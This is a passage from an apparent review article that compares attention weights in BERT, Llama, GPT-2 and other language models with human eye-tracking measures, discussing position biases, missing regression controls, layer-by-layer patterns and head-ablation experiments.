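Llama's correlations may be low in large part because of how the researchers calculated its scores. They averaged the attention each word receives from all tokens, but Llama's tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. The sentence therefore receives no attention from the instruction before it, and its last word receives attention only from itself and any punctuation that follows.

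Suppose an instruction of 20 tokens precedes a sentence of 20, and every token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see. The first word of the sentence then receives

$$\frac{1}{21} + \frac{1}{22} + \dots + \frac{1}{40} \approx 0.68$$

in total, and the last word receives 1/40, or 0.025. The first word scores 27 times as high even though no token prefers it.

The position effect can hide a good match. Suppose Llama's preferences among words did not depend on position, correlated with gaze at 0.69, as BERT's first layer does, and varied from word to word by half their mean. Multiplying them by the position effect in this example would lower the correlation to about 0.40, the same as Llama's best layer achieved. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that position alone could produce a gap of this size. Dividing each word's score by the score it would receive under even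 attention would remove the problem.

Saliency has a similar bias, because a word in a left-to-right model can influence predictions only for later words. Mouratidi and Poesio describe correcting for position only in flow, where they applied a decay to offset the advantage of early tokens. They suspect the decay diluted the signal. Flow's correlations of −0.11 and 0.05 were both statistically significant, but with more than 6,000 words in each task, even a correlation of 0.03 would be significant.

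### The rise towards the last layers

Llama's match with gaze peaked in the second layer, fell, and then rose somewhat towards the last layers. Mouratidi and Poesio suggest that the final layers resemble the higher-level processing that also guides the eyes, such as forming expectations from context.

Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for Reading Times*, found a similar curve using the vectors inside a model instead of its attention weights. They predicted reading times from each of the 24 layers of mGPT, a multilingual left-to-right model. On the Provo corpus, the early layers predicted best, the middle layers did worse, and the last layer did better again. The last layer improved because the model computes its next-word probabilities from that layer's vector, which therefore contains much of the information in surprisal. Llama's late attention layers are less directly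 connected to its next-word probabilities. Nobody has yet shown that their match with gaze would survive a control for surprisal, since Mouratidi and Poesio did not repeat their regression layer by layer.

### How much attention adds to the text properties

For each model and task, the researchers compared the regression on text properties alone with three others that each added one of the scores. They report adjusted $R^2$, the share of variation explained, reduced slightly for the number of predictors.

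For BERT, regressions with any of the three scores did significantly better than the baseline of text properties alone. Flow gave the best result, with an $R^2$ of about 0.5. For Llama, regressions with raw attention reached an $R^2$ of 0.3 to 0.4, and both raw attention and saliency improved significantly on the baseline. Flow helped in only one of four comparisons.

The total of 0.5 includes what the text properties explain by themselves. Mouratidi and Poesio describe the gain from attention as significant without putting a number on it, but their t-values allow a rough estimate. A t-value is a coefficient divided by its standard error, and the variation that a predictor adds to a regression is

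$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{t^2\,(1 - R^2)}{N - p - 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of words used for fitting and $p$ the number of predictors. Flow had the largest t-values, on a chart whose scale runs to 60. With about 5,100 words of ordinary reading and an $R^2$ of 0.5, a t-value of 40 would mean a gain of 16 percentage points, and one of 60 a gain of 35. Morger and colleagues' regressions on ZuCo, in which first-layer attention added 30 points to word length and frequency, point to a similar size.

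Sentence length could supply a good part of this gain, since the gaze measures and the model scores are both shares of a sentence's total. The fraction of the variation in reading shares that comes from sentence length is

$$\frac{v^2}{v^2 + c^2(1 + v^2)}$$

where $v$ is the standard deviation of $1/n$ across words, divided by its mean, and $c$ is the same ratio for reading times within a sentence. With plausible values of 0.5 and 0.7, the fraction is 29%. Attention shares also reflect sentence length, but their own variation within sentences dilutes the effect. If they vary by 40% of their mean, attention that has nothing to do with gaze within a sentence would still add about 16 points.

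That is as large as the lower estimate of the gain and about half the higher estimate. BERT's attention may well predict something beyond the four text properties, but the regression can't show how much until it includes the number of words in the sentence.

Significance tests are little help here because even tiny gains can be significant. In the relation search, adding Llama's saliency significantly reduced the errors even though its regression coefficient was not significant.

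### The text properties each model follows

BERT's scores were higher for long words, rare words and content words, and were only slightly related to surprisal. Llama's raw attention showed the same tendencies more weakly, and all three of Llama's scores correlated more with surprisal than with any other text property.

Mouratidi and Poesio attribute this difference to training. They think filling in hidden words, as BERT learned to do, is closer to reading for comprehension than predicting the next word, as Llama learned to do. Word position could also explain Llama's link with surprisal. Words near the start of a sentence tend to be harder to predict because little context precedes them, and they get high attention scores because more tokens can attend to them.

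The text-only baselines for BERT and Llama also differ, because each uses surprisal from the model being tested. Tsipidi and colleagues cite earlier findings that surprisal from larger models often fits human reading times worse. Some of the gap between an $R^2$ of 0.5 for BERT and 0.3 to 0.4 for Llama could therefore come from the different baselines.

BERT's attention correlates with word length and frequency but still improves a prediction that already includes them. Two invented cases show how this can happen. In both, word length correlates with reading time at 0.6, so length alone explains 36% of the variation in reading time, and attention correlates with length at 0.6.

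| | Attention is length plus noise | Attention also tracks something else |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of attention with reading time | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Explained by length alone | 36% | 36% |
| Explained by length and attention | 36% | 54% |

Attention is equally tied to length in both cases. The part of attention that length cannot predict is related to reading time only in the second case, where attention adds 18 points. BERT's results resemble the second case. The link could come from a word's role in its context, but it could also come from sentence length or spillover from the previous word.

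In the regression with BERT's flow, only length and surprisal remained significant among the text properties. Frequency is one of the most dependable influences on gaze, but it was no longer significant, presumably because flow and length already captured nearly all the information it could add.

### Missing controls

*The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) uses far more controls. It covers six eye-tracking datasets and two in which readers revealed words one at a time. The controls include the length and frequency of each word and the two before it, the product of length and frequency, the word's position in the sentence, several forms of surprisal and the number of tokens in the word. The terms for earlier words capture spillover, and the product lets the effect of frequency depend on length. Mouratidi and Poesio's regression has none of these terms and assumes that each text property has a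 straight-line effect.

The omitted control most likely to matter for Llama is a word's position in the sentence. In *Aggregated Transformer Attention Measures Predict Reading Times Beyond Surprisal*, Mielczarek and Kallmeyer tested a small left-to-right model similar to GPT-2. Attention improved predictions beyond frequency, length and surprisal, but none of the improvements remained significant after they added position. They point out that position may itself reflect growing demands on memory, so the attention effects need not be spurious, but a regression without position can't separate the effects of attention from those of position.

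Mouratidi and Poesio also did not test models with random weights, which had a predictive power of about 0.3 in Zou and colleagues' study. Those predictions used 144 fitted coefficients, so a single score from a random BERT would probably do worse. But its scores would still sum to 1 in every sentence, so any gain it produced would show how much sentence length and tokenization contribute without training.

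Besides differing from BERT in the direction in which it processes text, Llama has over 70 times as many parameters, a different vocabulary and much more training text. Mouratidi and Poesio acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of size, and recommend comparing models of similar size, which GPT-2 would allow. Bensemann and colleagues had found that size made little difference within the BERT family, but all their models were far smaller than the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

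The average of ZuCo's twelve readers is fairly stable, so the small sample is less of a problem for the correlations themselves than for generalising to other readers. Brandl and Hollenstein found that the match with attention varies with how many words a person skips, and twelve people may not represent the range of readers.

### Other evidence on shallow and deep layers

Mouratidi and Poesio cite a 2024 study by Anastasia Kozlova and colleagues that also found strong correlations with gaze in early layers, when people and models had to work out what a pronoun refers to.

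Ikhwantri's thesis compares gaze with gradients and with attention, usually from the last layer, in models trained for ZuCo's tasks. It takes up the subject of a 2023 article by Ikhwantri and colleagues. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between BERT's scores and the number of fixations on each word, so lower values mean a closer match.

| Task | Gradient | Attention |
|---|---|---|
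| Film reviews | 0.67 | 1.39 |
| Relation search | 0.78 | 3.00 |
| Ordinary reading, with BERT trained to find answers | 0.80 | 0.34 |

In the first two tasks, attention was much further from gaze than gradients were, as in other results for the last layer. In the third, attention was closer than gradients, but this does not show that BERT attended to the words that mattered. An average word inside the answer received 0.061 of BERT's attention, and one outside it received 0.060. The figures for human gaze were 0.070 and 0.059. The difference was much larger for gradients, at 0.135 and 0.048. Human gaze is spread fairly evenly over a sentence, so a model that spreads its attention evenly will diverge little from it, whatever the task.

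Ikhwantri also found that most scores were closer to the length of the first fixation than to the number of fixations. The differences were small, and evenness may explain them too, because a long word often gets several fixations but its first fixation needn't be much longer than a short word's. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found the opposite order using correlations, which evenness does not raise.

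In *The Role of Eye-Tracking Data in Encoder-Based Models* (2025), Domenichelli, Dini and colleagues trained a multilingual RoBERTa to predict the eye movements of individual readers, 25 reading in English and 9 in Italian. After this training, attention from the token at the start of the sentence correlated more strongly with total reading time, especially in the deeper layers.

Words of two or three letters generally gained attention, as did articles, prepositions and auxiliary verbs, although people tend to skip all of these when reading. Domenichelli and colleagues found this unexpected and suggest that such words help the model build the structure of a sentence. Their use of the absolute value of each correlation may also partly explain the result, because a layer that gave the most attention to the words people look at least would count as a strong match.

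Tsipidi and colleagues' results bear on whether shallow layers correspond to the first reading of a word and deep layers to later processing. After controlling for standard text properties, they found which of mGPT's 24 layers best predicted each measure:

| Data | First fixation | Gaze duration | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Provo | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English, encyclopedic texts | 2 | 5 | 3 |
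| Greek | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| Hebrew | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Russian | 5 | 2 | 24 |
| Turkish | 2 | 24 | 3 |

They see a parallel between the order of the layers and the stages of reading. The first column fits this well, since an early layer best predicted the first fixation in every dataset. But in the last column, an early layer also best predicted total reading time in four of the six datasets, including both English ones, which does not fit the parallel well. Total reading time includes the first reading, so a separate measure of rereading would be a fairer test.

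In English, the early layers predicted gaze duration better than surprisal did. For total reading time, surprisal was better on Provo, but the third layer was better on the encyclopedic texts. An early layer's vector largely identifies the word, and with 2,048 numbers per vector, a regression can learn how long people usually look at particular words. Running models with random weights would have shown how much of the early layers' success comes from word identity alone, but Tsipidi and colleagues lacked the resources to run them.

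## Heads and layers in other left-to-right models

In most experiments with BERT, the first layer matches gaze best. In models that see only earlier words, the best-matching layer depends on how researchers measure the match. In two studies that gave each word one score, the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 and several larger models matched reading times better than the shallow layers. But when researchers compared attention between pairs of words with readers' backward eye movements, GPT-2's match fell with depth, much as BERT's does.

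### How the restriction changes a word's score

A left-to-right model learns to predict the next word, so each head gives zero weight to later tokens, which would reveal the answer. Column means are therefore biased towards early words, as they were for Llama.

When a left-to-right model spreads attention evenly in "the treaty failed", the column means are 0.61 for "the", 0.28 for "treaty" and 0.11 for "failed". Averaging each column over only the words that can attend to it still favors earlier words. The scores become 0.61, 0.42 and 0.33, because attention from words near the start is divided among fewer words, so each receives a larger share.

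Later words also cannot change the vectors of earlier ones. In "the bank by the river flooded", GPT-2's vector for "bank" is the same whatever follows, unlike BERT's. A reader who reaches "river" can look back at "bank", but GPT-2 could reflect this only in the attention weights from "river" and later words to "bank".

### GPT-2's 144 heads

Wang, Li and colleagues tested the base version of GPT-2 in *Probing Large Language Models from A Human Behavioral Perspective* (2023, published at a workshop in 2024). Like BERT-base, this model has 12 layers of 12 heads. The gaze data came from ZuCo 2.0, in which 18 people read 349 sentences normally and 390 with a task.

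The researchers calculated Spearman correlations between each head's values and five gaze measures: first fixation duration, single fixation duration, gaze duration, total reading time and go-past time. Single fixation duration applies only to words that a reader fixated exactly once. Go-past time runs from the first fixation on a word until the eyes move beyond it to the right, and includes any returns to earlier words.

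In GPT-2, attention matched gaze weakly in layers 1 to 4 and more strongly in the middle and upper layers, with no decline towards the top. BERT shows the reverse pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's deeper layers attend more to the important words in a sentence, as readers do.

However, they do not state how they turned a head's attention matrix into one score per word. Averaging each column would favour early words, unlike using the last token's row, so the two methods could rank the layers differently. They also did not control for word length, frequency, surprisal or position, so the deeper layers may simply follow these properties more closely.

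Another of their results raises doubts about how they matched GPT-2's values to words. In ordinary reading, the probability GPT-2 gave a word had a correlation of 0.30 with total reading time, which would mean that people looked longer at predictable words. For the five other language models they tested, the correlations were between −0.33 and −0.53. Reading time normally rises with surprisal, so the correlation should be negative, although Wang and colleagues consider GPT-2's positive one more human-like. Shifting the probabilities by one word could make the correlation positive, because predictable function words often follow long content words. If a similar error affected the attention scores, the layer pattern would be unreliable too.

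Wang and colleagues also examined the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer. In GPT-2, its output correlated with gaze at the very bottom of the model, less so by the third layer, and most strongly in the middle layers, peaking in the sixth. GPT-2's lowest layers therefore seem to contain information about words that relates to reading time, even if their attention weights barely reflect it.

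### People reading chatbot answers

In their study of people judging chatbot answers, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also tested Phi-1.5, Mistral 7B and several versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, including some trained to follow instructions. They added three reward models, which score how good a response is. For each response, they averaged attention over the heads in each layer and correlated the attention each word received with its reading time.

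The left-to-right models typically had low correlations in the first few layers and their highest in the middle and upper layers, as Wang and colleagues had found for GPT-2. Phi-1.5 was the exception, with higher correlations in its early layers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues think this is because it is small, with 1.3 billion parameters. But size is probably not the reason, because GPT-2 base has about a tenth as many parameters and showed the opposite pattern in Wang and colleagues' study.

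Llama 3.1-8B behaved differently in Mouratidi and Poesio's study, where the second layer matched gaze best. The same model can therefore produce different layer curves, and the length of the text may be one reason. Mouratidi and Poesio used single sentences with an instruction in front, while the chatbot responses averaged 58 words. With even attention and no prompt, the first of 58 words would receive about 270 times as much attention as the last:

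$$58 \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{58}\right) \approx 270$$

A layer that spreads its attention broadly would then rank words mostly by their position in the response. If the shallow layers do this more than the deep ones, position alone could make their attention appear less similar to that of human readers.

It could also explain some of BERT's advantage. BERT and RoBERTa consistently matched gaze better than the left-to-right models. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suggest that processing context in both directions is closer to human reading, although that is not true of a reader's first pass through a text.

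The reward models matched gaze better when the researchers put the prompt before the response. Participants had also read the prompt first, so Lopez-Cardona and colleagues see this as a sign that the models benefit from the same context. But a prompt also weakens the position effect, which could itself improve the match. With a 20-word prompt, the first word of a 58-word response would receive about 105 times as much attention as the last, instead of 270 times. Running the models with an unrelated prompt of the same length would separate the two explanations.

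Training a model to follow instructions or judge responses did not generally bring its attention closer to gaze, even though the participants were judging responses. Attention in the base version of Llama 3.1 usually correlated more strongly with gaze than attention in its instruction-trained and reward versions. Llama 3 and 3.1 had lower correlations than the older Llama 2.

The study did not control for text properties. Word length alone had an average correlation of 0.43 with total reading time, so some of the match may come from length. The gaze data are also noisy, since no more than three people read each response. If any two readers correlated at 0.3, even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only 0.75 with the average of three readers.

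### Backward eye movements

Attention in a left-to-right model may be better compared with backward eye movements, as Wu and colleagues do, than with reading time, because a backward movement and an attention weight both link a word to an earlier one. The reading time on a word such as "treaty" does not show which later word, if any, the reader came back from. To compare attention with reading time, researchers have to combine all the weights that "treaty" receives, which discards the information about which word each weight came from.

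Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, used this method with 52 native and 56 non-native speakers of English, who read five science articles one sentence at a time. They counted backward eye movements instead of measuring their duration, partly to reduce the influence of word length. For each layer, they predicted a reader's counts from the attention weights of all its heads. They then divided the share of variation that these predictions explained by the share that the average of the reader's group could explain, which they treated as a ceiling.

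| Model | Heads per layer | Best layer, native readers | Best layer, non-native readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) | 20 | 35% of ceiling | 40% of ceiling |
| LLaMA 7B | 32 | 53% | 62% |
| LLaMA 13B | 40 | 56% | 64% |
| LLaMA 30B | 52 | 63% | 69% |
| LLaMA 65B | 64 | 64% | 70% |

GPT-2 Large's match dropped quickly in the deeper layers, whereas LLaMA's stayed high throughout. The match therefore declines with depth in some left-to-right models, as well as in models like BERT that see the whole text. GPT-2 Large is bigger than the model Wang and colleagues tested, but the switch from single words to pairs may matter more than the difference in size.

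GPT-2 Large did only slightly better than a baseline that uses no language model. Gao and colleagues also predicted eye movements from three simple patterns: going to the first word of the sentence, going to the previous word and staying on the same word. For native readers, these patterns explained 4.7% of the variation, which is about 30% of the 15.6% ceiling, compared with 35% of the ceiling for GPT-2 Large. For non-native readers, the patterns reached about 36% of the ceiling, compared with 40% for GPT-2 Large.

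The simple patterns also help explain why every model matched non-native readers better, since those readers followed the patterns more closely. Brandl and Hollenstein had earlier found that multilingual BERT matched second-language readers better too.

Larger models have more heads, so the regression can fit more noise. With about 7,400 word pairs, 64 useless predictors would explain about 0.9% of the variation, or 5 to 6 points on the native readers' scale, and 20 would explain about 2 points. The difference accounts for only a small part of the 29-point gap between GPT-2 Large and LLaMA 65B.

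Gao and colleagues calculated that a model with 100 billion parameters would reach 89% of the ceiling for native readers if the trend continued. That seems much too high given their own figures. An 84-fold increase in size, from GPT-2 Large to LLaMA 65B, raised the score by 29 points. At the same rate per doubling, going from 65 billion to 100 billion parameters would add only about 3 points.

*Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the effect of size with regression models tested on held-out sentences. Larger versions of LLaMA predicted native readers' backward eye movements better, but four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, did not differ significantly. Training models to follow instructions made no difference. The benefit of size contrasts with earlier findings that surprisal from larger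 models fits reading times worse.

Comparing pairs of words does not remove every effect of position. The second word of a sentence has only one earlier word to attend to, while the tenth has nine, so each of the nine receives a smaller share on average. A reader also has more places to jump back to from the tenth word. Evenly spread attention could therefore correlate with backward eye movements without reflecting any preference among words. The regression analyses do not control for the number of earlier words or for the distance between the two words in a pair.

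### Language models with and without visual training

In May 2026, Wu and colleagues used data from the native readers in the same collection to test whether training on images makes a model's attention more human-like. They compared three language models with vision-language models built from them: Qwen2-7B with Qwen2-VL-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B with DeepSeek-VL-7B, and Mistral-7B with Idefics2-8B. All six received only text during the test.

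The vision-language model predicted backward eye movements significantly better in the Qwen2 pair (p = 0.007) and the DeepSeek pair (p = 0.002), but not in the Mistral pair (p = 0.17). The differences were tiny. In a smaller Qwen2 pair, where the result was also significant, visual training raised $R^2$ by 0.0015.

The participants read the articles in a brain scanner, so Wu and colleagues also used the attention weights to predict brain activity five seconds after each backward eye movement, when the blood-flow response peaks. Averaged over the whole cortex, visual training made practically no difference in any of the three pairs. In the Qwen2 and DeepSeek pairs, the vision-language model did relatively better on sentences with more visual vocabulary, but visual vocabulary explained only 2.0% and 2.8% of the variation between sentences.

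DeepSeek's two versions also differed in how much attention went to the first word of a sentence. On average, the first word received 79% of later words' attention in the language model and 15% in the vision-language model. When the first word's share is large, the weights on other words are hard to compare. If it receives 70% of one word's attention and 90% of the next word's, the share left for all other words falls from 30% to 10%. The vision-language model may have predicted eye movements better partly because less of its attention went to the first word. This can't be the whole explanation, because that model also did better when Wu and colleagues used the models' vectors instead of their attention weights.

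The vision-language models also received a great deal of additional text, so visual training is not the only possible cause. The results also do not show which depth matches readers best, because the procedure used the training articles to select one layer and produced a single score for each model.

### Removing heads that resemble human gaze

A head's attention can resemble human gaze without the head contributing much to a model's answers. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues tested this in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (September 2026) by removing heads from 17 left-to-right models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The task was abstract pattern completion, not passage reading. People saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the eighth, here B. The models received three solved examples first, with words or symbols in place of icons.

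Some heads, which Pinier and colleagues call novelty heads, attended most to a symbol that appeared only once, like the B in AAABAAA. Their attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with the share of time people spent looking at each icon, and the correlation was positive in all 17 models. The researchers first subtracted each position's average, so the correlation measures how gaze and attention shift from one pattern to another. Without this step, the average correlation was −0.05.

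Pinier and colleagues removed heads by setting their output to zero. Llama 3.1-70B answered 71.5% of the questions correctly before any heads were removed, and 63.5% after they removed the 800 heads, out of 5,120, that best fitted the novelty profile. Removing 800 random heads typically brought accuracy below 50%. Averaged over all 17 models, removing 30% of the heads in order of novelty left accuracy 14 percentage points higher than removing the same number at random.

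The result was different for heads whose outputs resembled human brain activity, which Pinier and colleagues measured with electrodes on the scalp. Removing these heads did more harm than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models. The largest extra loss was 12.8 percentage points, compared with 42.6 for heads chosen by their estimated effect on the answer. The finding that human-like heads matter less than random ones therefore applies only to the heads that resembled gaze.

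Even for novelty heads, the experiment does not prove that attending to the unusual symbol is useless. On average, 47% of a model's heads fitted the novelty profile. If that share holds for Llama 3.1-70B, about two thirds of its novelty heads remained after the researchers removed 800, and the remaining heads may have performed the same function. Random removal also takes out some of the few heads that matter most for the answer.

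The match with gaze is ambiguous too. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that appeared only once was also the correct answer. The correlation averaged 0.47 for those five patterns and 0.12 for the other three, so people may have looked at the symbol because it was unusual or because they had worked out the answer.

Still, the results support a finding by Brandl and colleagues. They revealed words to BERT one at a time and found that the scores closest to human gaze are not necessarily the best guide to what a model needs. To test this for passage reading, researchers could take a BERT fine-tuned on exam questions, rank its 144 heads by how well each predicts reading time, and remove them in that order. They could then compare the drop in correct answers with the drop from removing random heads in the same layers. This would show whether the heads that best predict reading time also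 help BERT answer the questions.
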